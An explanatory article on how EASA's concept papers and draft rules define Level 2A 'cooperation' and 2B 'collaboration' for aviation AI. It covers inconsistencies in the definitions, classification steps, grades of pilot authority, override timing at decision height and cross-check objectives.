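# Human-AI cooperation and collaboration in EASA's Level 2A and 2B categories

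## EASA's AI levels and the documents that define them

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs, drafts civil aviation rules for the European Commission to adopt, and works with the national authorities that oversee airlines, airports and air traffic services. It also publishes a scheme that sorts aviation AI into levels by how a person and a machine share decisions. At Level 1, the person decides with help from the machine. At Level 2, the machine can choose and carry out actions while a person watches over it and can overrule it. At Level 3, the machine decides with little or no human involvement.

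EASA splits Level 2 into two categories. In Level 2A, "cooperation", the system helps a pilot or controller reach their own goal, and the designers decide beforehand how to divide the tasks. In Level 2B, "collaboration", the person and the system work towards a shared goal, maintain shared situational awareness and can reassign tasks as they go.

### What a concept paper is

The levels come from a series of EASA concept papers, which are not law. Binding EU aviation law starts with the Basic Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2018/1139) and the more detailed regulations under it. Below these, EASA issues certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, which describe ways of satisfying the law. EASA uses concept papers to set out what it expects to require before the rules and guidance are in place, so that companies designing machine-learning systems can plan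 ahead. In Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA warns that the text "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and that nothing in it guarantees final approval.

EASA can still bring the material into a certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document for settling points particular to that project. Patrick Ky, then the agency's executive director, wrote in the foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that certification projects were already applying the first two concept papers through special conditions. A special condition is a requirement that EASA writes for one product with a novel feature, and the applicant has to meet it. An expectation from a concept paper can therefore bind one manufacturer years before it applies to the rest.

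The main content of a concept paper is its numbered objectives, which set out what is expected of the applicant, the organisation seeking approval. An objective usually begins "The applicant should". The letters in its number show the subject: CO for characterising the application, CL for classifying it, and HF for human factors. Many objectives are followed by an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's provisional account of how an applicant could meet the objective.

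Objective CO-05, for example, is that the applicant should document how it collects end users' input and takes it into account during development. (An end user is a person who works with the system in operation, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.) The anticipated means of compliance is to involve end users' representatives in planning, design, validation, verification and certification, and to keep a record of their involvement. CO-01 bears more directly on Level 2. Under this objective, the applicant should list every end user, along with their role, expertise and level of teaming with the system (none, cooperation or collaboration). Because the level is listed separately for each end user, one system could cooperate with a pilot and have no teaming relationship with another user.

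Some objectives do not yet have a developed means of compliance, particularly for the most safety-critical uses, so EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts stay below the highest assurance levels. For airborne equipment, this excludes levels A and B, where level A covers failures that could be catastrophic. Unsupervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled data, can go no higher than level D. EASA also acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

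### The levels

The examples below for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA's Issue 02. The example for Level 1A matches one of its worked use cases, and those for Levels 0 and 3B are illustrations. Level 0 appears in the paper EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A model that processes sensor data and has no contact with the crew |
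| 1A: human augmentation | Gathers, organises or predicts information for a person | A prediction of an aircraft's climb rate for a controller |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports a person's choice between options | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically, and may also decide, while the person can check and override everything | An assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach before landing |
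| 2B: collaboration | Takes some decisions in relative independence, under supervision | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while a person steps in after an alert | A fleet of drones whose operator ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | A drone flight that nobody supervises |

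The biggest step for a pilot or controller is from Level 1 to Level 2. A Level 1 system's error can affect the flight only through a human decision. A Level 2 system can select an action and carry it out, so protection against its errors depends on the person's ability to notice and intervene. EASA nevertheless treats accountability at both levels as unchanged from current practice, with the end user still answerable for the operation. It expects to need new thinking about who is accountable only for Level 3, where the system has full authority to decide and act.

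Under Issue 02, EASA classifies only systems that contain machine learning. Ordinary autopilots have flown aircraft for decades without a pilot moving the controls, but they have no AI level because engineers wrote their rules by hand. The levels are therefore a poor guide to how automated a cockpit is overall. Issue 02 also covers only models that developers have frozen before approval, so a 2B system may hand tasks back and forth during a flight but may not keep learning.

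The labels have also changed. Issue 02 attributes three levels to EASA's Roadmap, while the September 2026 paper attributes four to the same Roadmap. Issue 02 calls all of Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the newer paper calls it "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft of Issue 03, EASA now uses "teaming" only for 2B and separates Level 0 from Level 1 only by whether an end user interacts directly with the system. A personal essay is weak evidence for regulatory wording, but the change of name in EASA's own paper is consistent with it.

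### The four-stage model behind the levels

EASA says its levels have two origins. One is industry's plans, in which most companies expected to start with assistance, move on to teaming and only then seek more autonomy. The other is "A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation", a human-factors paper that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

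Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens started from a simple account of how people handle information. A person takes in signals, makes sense of them, chooses what to do and does it. Each of these stages has a counterpart among the functions that a machine could perform, which gives four classes:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data.
- Information analysis covers what working memory and inference do in a person, such as working out where things are heading.
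- Decision-making is the selection of one option from several.
- Action implementation is the execution of that choice.

For example, when two aircraft are on converging paths, radar registers their positions (acquisition), and software projects both tracks forward and finds that they will pass too close (analysis). A person or system then chooses a remedy, such as a descent for one of them (decision), and the instruction is transmitted (action).

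Each of the four classes has its own scale from low to high automation. A conflict alert, for example, can handle acquisition and analysis almost alone and leave the rest to the controller. A system therefore has four levels of automation, and a single number would hide the differences between them.

EASA wanted a single level anyway, and reached it in two further steps. The first came from HARVIS, a European research project on cockpit assistants. According to EASA, the HARVIS researchers (Javier Nuñez and colleagues, 2019) used the four classes to build a scale of automation levels, and distinguished between automation that supports a person in performing a function and automation that performs the function automatically. For example, a tool that ranks diversion airports supports the pilot's decision, whereas a tool that picks the airport makes the decision automatically.

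The second step was EASA's own. It divided "automatic" into four grades by the person's hold over the system: directed, supervised, safeguarded and non-supervised.

Level 1A covers support for information acquisition and analysis, and Level 1B covers support for decisions, so these two levels follow the stages of the four-stage model. From Level 2A upwards, every level includes both decision and action, and the levels differ in the degree of human control. The four-stage model therefore gives good grounds for separating 1A from 1B but much weaker grounds for separating 2A from 2B. The distinction between 2A and 2B rests on EASA's notion of authority, which in Issue 02 means the ability to decide without the other member's approval.

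### From guidance towards rules

EASA set up an internal AI task force in October 2018 and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. Issue 01 of the concept paper followed in December 2021 and covered only Level 1. EASA intended the guidance to help prepare approvals until proper rules existed. Proposed Issue 02, which added Level 2, went out for public consultation in February 2023. In the consultation notice, EASA described human-AI teaming as a novel concept that needed new human-factors guidance because systems would now make decisions automatically under human oversight. EASA published Roadmap 2.0 in May 2023. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the final Issue 02 to 6 March 2024.

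The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems reach aviation through aviation rules. EASA is doing this work under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis for the work, which gives a non-binding text a good deal of influence over future binding ones. They set out four subtasks: a general framework for trustworthy AI, generic means of compliance and guidance for that framework, adaptations for the aviation domains that Article 108 covers, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of regulations and frameworks to amend has seventeen entries, including air operations, aircrew, air traffic controller licensing and air traffic management.

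The first product was NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA published in draft for comment on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA says on its page for the proposal that the framework should also allow AI into further aviation domains later. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second NPA would follow in 2026 to add the generic framework to the regulations for each domain.

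Separately, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge). In its announcement, EASA (2026) called it the last concept paper planned in Roadmap 2.0.

None of this had become rules by the time of EASA's AI conference in Cologne in September 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the NPA had closed in March, that EASA's responses were still pending and that the second proposal was yet to come. EASA's own conference paper that week still called Issue 03 "proposed", and EASA had issued no decision adopting the first NPA. Issue 02 was still the latest finished text to define 2A and 2B, but two later drafts could change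 the wording that applicants relied on.

### Two human teams

Aviation has long experience of two people sharing one job, and two of its standard pairings make useful comparisons for Level 2.

An airliner normally has two pilots, and at any moment one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and speed, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring typically handles the radio, reads the checklists, and moves the flaps and landing gear when the pilot flying calls for them. The pilot monitoring also watches the instruments and the other pilot, and speaks up when something departs from the plan. These roles do not depend on rank. The captain and first officer commonly take turns flying, and the captain remains in command either way. They can also swap roles mid-flight. One pilot hands over control aloud and the other confirms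 it, so both know who is flying.

Air traffic control centres divide the sky into sectors, and in many centres two controllers sit side by side to manage each one. The executive controller talks to the pilots and issues the instructions that keep aircraft apart. The planning controller works further ahead, studying the flights due to enter the sector, agreeing with neighbouring sectors on the height at which each flight will cross the boundary, and trying to remove conflicts before they reach the executive. Both see the same traffic. A planner who notices that the executive is busy can take over some of the coordination without being asked, and in quiet periods one controller may do both jobs.

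Both pairs have features of two EASA categories. They work from a written division of duties, which resembles 2A. But they also share a goal and an understanding of the traffic or the flight, and they reassign tasks between their members as the workload changes, all of which EASA reserves for 2B.

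## How a system is placed in Level 2A or 2B, and what follows

An AI-based system (in Issue 02, any system with at least one machine-learning model) can mix features of 2A and 2B, as a pair of pilots does. The level of such a system depends heavily on the wording of the definitions, which EASA words one way among the new concepts in the introduction to Issue 02 and another way at the start of its guidance on human-AI teaming.

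### The two definitions

In the introduction, cooperation (Level 2A) is a process in which the system works "to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal". The system follows a predefined pattern of tasks and gives the end user feedback on its decisions and actions. EASA calls this a "directive approach". Cooperation does not imply shared situation awareness, and communication is "not a paramount capability" for it.

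In collaboration (Level 2B), the end user and the system "work together and jointly to achieve a predefined shared goal". They solve a problem through a "co-constructive approach", which suggests that both contribute to the solution. Collaboration implies that they can share situation awareness and "readjust strategies and task allocation in real time", and communication is "paramount". EASA refers to shared "awareness" only for ease of reading, since a machine represents the situation but is not aware of it.

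The second version, in the human-factors chapter, departs from the first in several places:

| Point | Introduction | Human-factors chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in cooperation | The end user's "own goal" | The end user's "own objective and goal" |
| Style of cooperation | "Directive" | No mention |
| What cooperation does not imply | "Shared situation awareness" | "A shared vision" |
| Goal in collaboration | "Predefined shared goal" | "Common goal (or work individually on a defined goal)" |

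The words in brackets are the hardest to interpret. A system that works individually on a defined goal is hard to tell from a 2A system doing its assigned task, yet a shared goal is the first feature that distinguishes collaboration. An example in EASA's introduction suggests a milder reading, in which the pilot and the system share the goal of managing the flight profile but each works alone on part of it. During a descent, the system handles speed while the pilot handles attitude and trim.

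The second version also omits the word "predefined". If a passenger falls seriously ill, the crew's goal changes from reaching the destination to reaching a hospital. Under the first wording, a system can collaborate on the new goal only if its designers provided for it. The second wording allows a goal that the crew and the system settle on in flight.

Both versions require shared awareness and communication for collaboration but leave them optional for cooperation. A system can therefore show the pilot everything it has computed, or hold a conversation, and still be 2A, so fluent speech alone is not evidence of 2B.

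### Where the terms come from

EASA cites no source beside either definition, but the distinction resembles an older one from research on learning. Jeremy Roschelle and Stephanie Teasley drew it in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving* (1995), a study of students working in pairs on a computer simulation of motion. In their account, people working cooperatively divide the labour and each solve part of the problem, while people working collaboratively coordinate their efforts to solve it together and keep trying to build and maintain a shared conception of it. EASA's "co-constructive approach" and shared awareness are close to this description of collaboration. However, the students were equals, whereas in a cockpit someone must be able to overrule the partner.

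Human-factors researchers often use "cooperation" more broadly than EASA does. In *Towards a Cognitive Approach to Human-Machine Cooperation in Dynamic Situations* (2001), the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc defined two agents as cooperating when each pursues goals that can interfere with the other's, and each tries to manage the interference to make the other's work easier, or a common task if there is one. Cooperation in this sense can also include planning together and maintaining a common frame of reference, both of which EASA would count towards collaboration. A study of "human-machine cooperation" may therefore concern a system much closer to 2B than to 2A.

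### How the names changed

In the consultation draft of Issue 02, EASA called Level 2 "human-machine collaboration" in the foreword, "human-machine teaming" in the introduction, and "human-AI teaming" in the headings. In the final text, EASA settled on "human-AI teaming" and kept "collaboration" for 2B. It also expanded the section on teaming from about three pages to eight.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on what the framework means for aviation training, still follows the older usage by calling Level 2 as a whole "human-AI collaboration", but it also uses "collaboration" for 2B alone. Readers who see the word in the trade press therefore cannot be sure whether it means all of Level 2 or only 2B.

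EASA seems to have renamed Level 2 in NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for AI rules. 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a company blog post on the draft, summarises the scope clause (DS.AI.010) as covering "Human-AI cooperation or collaboration", though this may not be the draft's exact wording. EASA's announcement, as reported by Unmanned Airspace, still used the old name, human-AI teaming.

By June 2026, EASA was applying the new name retroactively. In its notice for Proposed Issue 03, it said that Issue 02 had explored "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". In the conference paper of September 2026, EASA mentions teaming only as a concept for which Issue 02 provided guidance.

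mefby's essay claims that "teaming" now means 2B alone. None of these documents confirms this, but Issue 02 makes it plausible. In a note in that issue, EASA ties the objectives in the teaming section to systems that support collaboration, so the section's guidance was already meant for 2B.

The essay suggests that the split between 2A and 2B has changed less in content than in name, since mefby's accounts of 2A and 2B in the new draft closely follow the definitions in Issue 02. The boundaries between levels depend on whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has. Goals, awareness and dialogue are not among the criteria.

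Pilots, manufacturers and others could object to the split in both consultations. When Ryan wrote, EASA had not yet published its responses on the NPA, including its answers to any objections to the split.

### Classifying a system step by step

In an invented example of the procedure in Issue 02, a manufacturer wants approval for a descent assistant in a two-pilot airliner. A machine-learning model predicts how quickly the aircraft will slow down, and the assistant uses the prediction to plan speeds and flap settings that will bring the aircraft to the runway at the time air traffic control has assigned. The assistant proposes each change to the crew and, when a pilot presses a button to accept, moves the throttles or flaps itself.

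Following EASA's objectives, the manufacturer would work through these steps:

1. List the end users, following CO-01. Here they are the two pilots and, with a teaming level of "none", any airline dispatcher who also uses the predicted arrival time.
2. Identify each end user's goals and high-level tasks, at the highest level at which the person and the system interact. "Slow and configure the aircraft for landing" is about right. "Estimate the headwind" is too small.
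3. Decide where the system begins and ends. On an aircraft, a system is a combination of related items that performs a function. In air traffic management, the legal definition of a "functional system" also takes in procedures and people, so a controller can be part of the system in one sense and its end user in another.
4. Write a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, who does what and within what limits. It should cover degraded modes as well as normal operation. A functional analysis then shows which functions fall to the machine-learning parts.
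5. Compare the high-level tasks with EASA's classification table, choose a level and justify the choice.

The table has two criteria, the function that the system performs and the authority that the end user keeps:

| Level | Function allocated to the system | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Support for decision-making | Full |
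| 2A | Directed decision and automatic action | Full |
| 2B | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

Under "directed" control, the end user can cross-check every decision, while under "supervised" control the system takes some of them in relative independence.

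EASA warns applicants not to split the system into small functions when they use the table. The descent assistant, for example, might contain a model that cleans up wind readings thousands of times a minute without human supervision. If classified alone, that model would look like Level 3B, unsupervised automation, although no pilot was meant to oversee it. Applicants should also leave out tasks that only the human performs and those that belong to subsystems without machine learning.

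A system with several parts or tasks may still reach more than one level, in which case it is classified at the highest. If the manufacturer added a function that changed speed without waiting for approval, that function could raise the whole assistant to 2B, even if the crew seldom used it. EASA instructs applicants who are in doubt between two levels to assume the higher one.

A system's AI level does not change during a flight. A descent assistant that swaps tasks with the crew only in busy airspace has the same level in a quiet cruise. EASA contrasts this with scales of automation, on which a system can move up or down as the flight progresses or after a failure. An AI level records the most that the system can do, so that EASA can decide during development which objectives to apply. It is therefore a poor description of how the person and the machine are working together at any given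 moment.

### The boundaries on either side of 2A

A system falls in Level 2A rather than 1B when it automatically makes and carries out decisions instead of only supporting them. EASA's example is an aircraft reaching decision height, the point on an instrument approach where the crew must either continue to land or go around. A 2A system can make that choice and carry it out, but the pilot can still go around after the system has decided to land. Level 2A also includes systems that automatically carry out a person's decision, and the descent assistant appears to be one of these.

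A note in the same passage makes this less clear. In it, EASA allows that a Level 1 system may also implement actions automatically without affecting its AI level. Yet in EASA's overview of the levels, the end user implements all actions at Level 1. For example, EASA treats suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to validate or amend as 1B. If the radio then tunes itself, it has carried out the pilot's decision, which also fits 2A.

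One way to reconcile the passages is to look at which part of the equipment performs the action. Since EASA excludes tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning, automatic tuning by an ordinary radio might not count. But the same reasoning could bring the descent assistant down to 1B if the manufacturer let a conventional autothrottle move the throttles, even though the pilot would notice no difference. The level would then depend on where the applicant drew the system's boundary two steps earlier.

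EASA attributes the capacity to decide and act automatically to both 2A and 2B, so this capacity does not distinguish them. A 2B system is one that can take over some authority for decisions, share situation awareness and readjust the division of tasks in real time. EASA joins these abilities with "and", but does not explain how to classify a system that has only one or two of them. Its example is a virtual co-pilot that has all three, shares the pilot's goals and speaks natural language, so it does not show how to classify such a system.

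### Five questions

Between them, the definitions, the classification table and the account of the boundaries use five features to separate 2A from 2B. They can be put as questions:

| Question | Level 2A | Level 2B | Where EASA uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal is it? | The end user's | Shared | Definitions |
| Who decides? | The end user can cross-check every decision | The system takes some decisions in relative independence | Table, boundary |
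| Can the division of tasks change during operation? | No | Yes, in real time | Definitions, boundary |
| Is awareness shared? | Not necessarily | Yes | Definitions, boundary |
| Is there two-way dialogue? | Not necessarily, but the system gives feedback | Yes | Definitions |

Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers. Four of them fit Level 2A, which allows either answer on awareness and dialogue, and one fits Level 2B. The other 27 fit neither level. Many of those are far-fetched, but designers could easily build systems that match some of them.

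The descent assistant becomes one with a few additions. The crew and the assistant both work to the arrival time air traffic control has assigned. When a pilot is busy on the radio, the assistant offers to take over the flaps. The pilot can accept or refuse, and can take the flaps back after accepting. A display shows the assistant's estimate of the wind, the aircraft's energy and the crew's current plan, and the pilots can correct any of these. Every change of speed or flaps still needs a pilot's approval. The assistant communicates through buttons and short messages, and cannot discuss a plan.

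Its goal is arguably shared, but that question is the weakest of the five, because the arrival time can also be described as the crew's own goal, which the assistant helps them to meet. The other answers are firmer: the pilots decide, the division of tasks can change, awareness is shared and there is no real dialogue.

The assistant is 2A under the classification table because the pilots keep full authority. However, it has two of the three abilities that mark 2B in the description of the boundary, and it fits the definition of 2B better than that of 2A. The main thing it lacks is dialogue. An applicant who was unsure which level applied would have to assume 2B.

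A good argument for placing the assistant in 2A is that EASA introduced the split "based on the notion of authority", and authority is the only criterion in its table that separates the two categories. On this view, a system with its own authority needs shared awareness and flexible tasks, but having them without that authority does not change its level. If Issue 03 sorts systems as mefby describes, by who decides and how much authority the AI holds, the assistant would be 2A and little doubt would remain. The argument against 2A is that the definitions in Issue 02 do not give authority this priority.

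A manufacturer that wanted to avoid 2B could change the design by fixing the division of tasks or removing the shared display. Either change would make the assistant easier to classify, but without the display the pilots would find it harder to notice that the assistant had misjudged the wind.

The rule about doubt works better for the opposite mix. Suppose a simpler assistant changes speed without waiting for approval, never exchanges tasks with the crew and shows them only the current setting. It makes decisions relatively independently, as a 2B system does, but lacks the shared awareness and dialogue meant to accompany that independence. The manufacturer would have to fill those gaps if the system were placed in 2B, but not if it were placed in 2A.

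### What the label changes

Every applicant must carry out the full trustworthiness analysis, which covers the character of the application, safety, security and ethics. The depth of the remaining guidance varies with the AI level and how critical the system is. For human factors, the main difference between 2A and 2B is that EASA ties the objectives in the teaming section to 2B.

The first of these, HF-01, is that the applicant should design the system to build its own situation representation, the machine's counterpart of situation awareness. This has to include the state of the end user as well as the state of the aircraft or the traffic. Ahead of the objectives, EASA lists the capabilities it expects a collaborating system to need:

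- sharing elements of situation awareness;
- identifying and diagnosing abnormal situations;
- evaluating a solution that the end user proposes;
- negotiating and arguing;
- adapting.

At 2A, the descent assistant's manufacturer could concentrate on showing the crew what the assistant was about to do and letting them refuse it. At 2B, the manufacturer would face objectives for a machine that monitors the pilots' condition and evaluates their counter-proposals. EASA wrote the 2B objectives with a "holistic support system" made up of other systems in mind, whereas it expects 2A systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems. A modest tool placed in 2B under the rule about doubt would therefore have to meet objectives designed for a much bigger system.

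EASA also forecasts how much each level will change the way people interact with their equipment. It expects no change at 1A, a medium change at both 1B and 2A, a high change at 2B and a very high one at 3A. The expected change is thus no greater at 2A than at 1B, although 2A is where the machine starts to act on its own decisions. This is partly reasonable, because the fixed division of tasks at 2A resembles the autopilot modes that pilots already use. But a person supervising an automatic system can miss its errors whether or not it shares a goal or holds a conversation, and the burden of supervision begins at 2A.

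The forecast also doesn't quite match the objectives. For 1A, EASA considers existing guidance on interface design sufficient. For both 2A and 2B, it expects to adapt existing human-factors certification requirements and add criteria for new kinds of interaction and interface, for teaming, and for assigning roles and tasks. A 2A applicant could reasonably expect teaming criteria as a result, but the objectives in the teaming section are addressed to 2B. The forecast distinguishes the two levels more clearly on explanations. At 2A, end users need explanations to work with the system towards their own goal, and at 2B they also need them to negotiate and argue with it.

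The limit on safety-critical uses is the same for every AI level. Besides excluding airborne assurance levels A and B, EASA will initially refuse machine-learning parts that need software assurance level 1 or 2, the most demanding on the scale for air traffic management. In practice, the limit may restrict 2B systems most, because a virtual co-pilot takes over work from a human pilot, and a serious failure in some of that work could endanger the aircraft.

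The later drafts appear to adjust this ceiling without tying it to 2A or 2B. According to 120magl, the scope clause of NPA 2025-07 excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service. In Issue 02, EASA allowed no reduction of assurance levels for items inside the machine-learning part of a system. mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 may allow a reduction of one level if the applicant can show that the system makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA kept the ceiling from Issue 02, a function at level B could then be reduced to C and qualify. That would matter more to the makers of a virtual co-pilot than the choice between 2A and 2B.

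## Authority: who may decide and who may overrule

In Issue 02, EASA uses "authority" to mean the freedom to decide without the other team member's approval. Either the person or the machine can have it. For example, a pilot who can lower the landing gear without the system's approval has authority over the gear, as does a system that can lower it without the pilot's approval.

Authority in this sense differs from the power to overrule. If a captain lets the first officer choose when to start the descent, the first officer has authority because the choice needs no approval, even though the captain can still cancel the descent a moment later. EASA uses both ideas to distinguish Level 2A from Level 2B, and much of the trouble with Level 2A comes from the difference between the two ideas.

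### The four grades

The table shows what the end user can do under each of EASA's four grades of control. Its last column applies each grade to the descent assistant from the previous section, at the moment the aircraft needs to slow down.

| Grade | What the end user can do | End user's authority | Slowing down in a descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed (2A) | Monitor the system, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | The assistant shows the new speed first, and a pilot can refuse it |
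| Supervised (2B) | Monitor the system and intervene in every action, while the system takes some decisions in relative independence | Partial | The assistant picks a speed and starts to slow down, and a pilot who disagrees can reverse it |
| Safeguarded (3A) | Override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert | Limited | The assistant runs the descent and alerts a pilot if something goes wrong |
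| Non-supervised (3B) | Nothing, because no end user is involved | Not applicable | Nobody is watching |

The pilot can intervene in every action at both Level 2A and Level 2B, and EASA calls the ability to intervene a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2 as a whole. The levels differ in that a pilot at 2A can check each decision, while a pilot at 2B can only react to some decisions once the aircraft has begun to respond.

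Unlike the definition of "directed", the definition of "supervised" also includes shared situation awareness. This makes sense because a pilot who can't check a decision beforehand has to understand the situation well enough to notice a bad decision from its effects.

In the safeguarded grade, the end user may regain partial or full authority, depending on events and on how the designers planned the operation. The end user's authority can therefore change during a flight, although the system's AI level is fixed.

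Proposed Issue 03 may complicate the two highest grades. According to mefby, it adds "remote oversight", where a person intervenes only after an alert, and "delegated oversight", where an independent system monitors instead of a person. If EASA keeps delegated oversight, a flight with no human supervisor could still have a system able to overrule the AI.

### Full authority over a system that decides

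EASA's definitions are hard to apply to its own example of 2A, the system that decides at decision height whether to land. If the system decides to continue, the pilot can still go around, but nobody approved the decision, so the system had authority by EASA's definition. Yet EASA's classification table gives the end user full authority at 2A. EASA's overview of the levels, however, describes Level 2 as a partial release of authority to the system, without excepting 2A.

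A pilot has the last word with both 2A and 2B systems, but EASA gives the pilot full authority with a 2A system and only partial authority with a 2B system. Full authority must therefore require more than having the last word.

Another possibility is that the system only carries out a standing instruction. The pilot chose an automatic landing, the procedure sets the conditions for continuing below decision height, and the system applies them. The word "directed" fits this reading, and so does EASA's remark that a Level 2 system decides "under the direction and oversight of the end user". The reading fits less well when the system, rather than the pilot, has to judge whether a condition is met, such as whether a blurred camera image shows the runway.

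The interpretation that fits most of the text counts a decision as approved if the pilot had a chance to reject it and did not. Under this interpretation, the pilot of a 2A system always knows about a decision in time to reject it before it has effects that are hard to undo, while a 2B system makes some decisions without giving the pilot that chance. This agrees with EASA's statement elsewhere in Issue 02 that feedback from a 2A system has to give the end user an opportunity to "double check or veto" any decision or action.

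On that reading, silence counts as approval only if the pilot could have checked in practice, which depends on the display, the workload and the time available. An applicant could not show that the pilot has full authority just by fitting an override button. The same software might give a pilot full authority in cruise, where there are minutes to consider a change of speed, but less authority near the ground.

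The auto-taxi system that EASA studied with Boeing is hard to classify because of one exception to the pilots' authority. The system moves an aircraft around an airport, and the pilots can override it at every point except one. When ground control issues a clearance, the system reads it back over the radio so that the controller can catch mistakes, and no human separately approves the readback. Issue 02 acknowledges that this leaves the pilots with only partial authority, as at 2B, but argues for 2A because the system resembles a 2A system in every other respect. In general, it says, a system should get the level it most closely matches.

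This contradicts EASA's own procedure, which assigns the highest applicable level and resolves doubt upwards. The Boeing argument gives the more sensible result here. The controller hears the readback and can correct it, and it would be odd to hold a taxi system to the requirements for a virtual co-pilot because of one radio call. But a "closest match" rule would be dangerous if the one exception were a decision to cross an active runway, because a count of features is a poor guide to how much an unchecked decision matters. The designers could also avoid the problem by displaying the readback for a few seconds before the system transmits it.

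The question has become more urgent as EASA has moved towards binding rules. EASA told Halldale that the proposed framework "classifies AI systems based on their level of authority", with safety impact as an additional criterion. mefby's essay describes Level 2 in Proposed Issue 03 as a "progressive release of partial authority" that the human can override at any moment. If the essay is accurate, Proposed Issue 03 still describes all of Level 2 in terms that Issue 02's classification table uses only for 2B.

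### The landing decision in seconds

A pilot who decides to land at 200 feet, a common decision height, has about 16 seconds to overrule that decision before the aircraft would reach the runway surface. This assumes an airliner approaching at 140 knots in still air, or about 236 feet a second. On a standard 3-degree path, it sinks at 236 × tan 3°, or about 12.4 feet a second.

The pilot has less time than that before the flare, when the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown. The figures below assume a flare at 30 feet. They include lower decision heights because crews often use automatic landing in fog and may then descend further before deciding.

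| Decision height | Time to the runway at a constant rate | Time to a flare at 30 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 16.2 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 100 feet | 8.1 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| 50 feet | 4.0 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

An airliner can usually still go around after the flare begins, and even after its wheels touch, until the crew selects reverse thrust. But the aircraft keeps sinking while the engines and wings respond, and a late go-around leaves less room for any other mistake.

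A pilot can easily press a go-around button within fourteen seconds, but has much less time to spare if they must first learn what the system has decided, look up from the instruments, find the runway lights, judge whether they are good enough and conclude that the system is wrong. At 50 feet, the pilot has no time for these steps.

EASA's guidance on explanations doesn't settle when the system should explain itself to the pilot. EASA advises that the more an explanation concerns a short-term, tactical matter, the more it should come before the decision or action. But it also says that in a time-critical situation the end user doesn't need an explanation in real time and can have it afterwards. The decision to land is both tactical and time-critical. An explanation after touchdown may help the crew trust the system next time, but it comes too late to help them check that landing.

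Pilots on conventional approaches handle the time limit by looking for the lights before they reach decision height. They commonly have a callout 100 feet above it, which adds another 8 seconds, so an attentive pilot already has an opinion by 200 feet. A pilot working with an automated system could have real "full authority" by making the same assessment alongside the system and comparing the answers. A pilot who waited for the system's decision before starting to review it would have very little. However, making the assessment in parallel saves the pilot almost no work, and saving work is one of the main reasons to automate the decision.

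The system also changes what happens when the pilot does nothing. On a conventional approach, a crew that cannot see the required lights at decision height must go around, and at many airlines the monitoring pilot takes over if the pilot flying fails to respond, so silence leads to a go-around. In EASA's example, if the system has decided to land and the pilot does not respond, the aircraft lands. A designer could restore the conventional default by making the system go around unless the pilot confirms the landing.

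An override also needs to leave the aircraft in a safe state. The EU's general checklist for trustworthy AI includes a check that designers have provided a "stop button" to abort an operation. EASA's aviation version replaces this with a procedure to "safely override" the operation, because a stop button may not suit every system. An aircraft landing at 100 feet, for example, cannot stop, so the pilot has to abandon the landing and climb. If the system merely disconnected, it would leave the pilot to do the hardest part of the task.

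### Asking for approval and allowing a veto

Under Objective HF-04 in EASA's guidance, the system should be able to request a cross-check from the end user when it makes a decision that existing procedures require a second person to validate. EASA bases this on the "two man rule" of cockpits and control rooms, where one person checks certain actions before another carries them out. The check catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing.

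To meet the objective, the applicant should design the system so that it:

- gives the end user the information in good time;
- leaves time to intervene, given the amount of information and how critical the action is;
- keeps the end user aware of the situation throughout the exchange.

The system should also choose a suitable channel for its request, such as the display when the pilot is listening to the radio.

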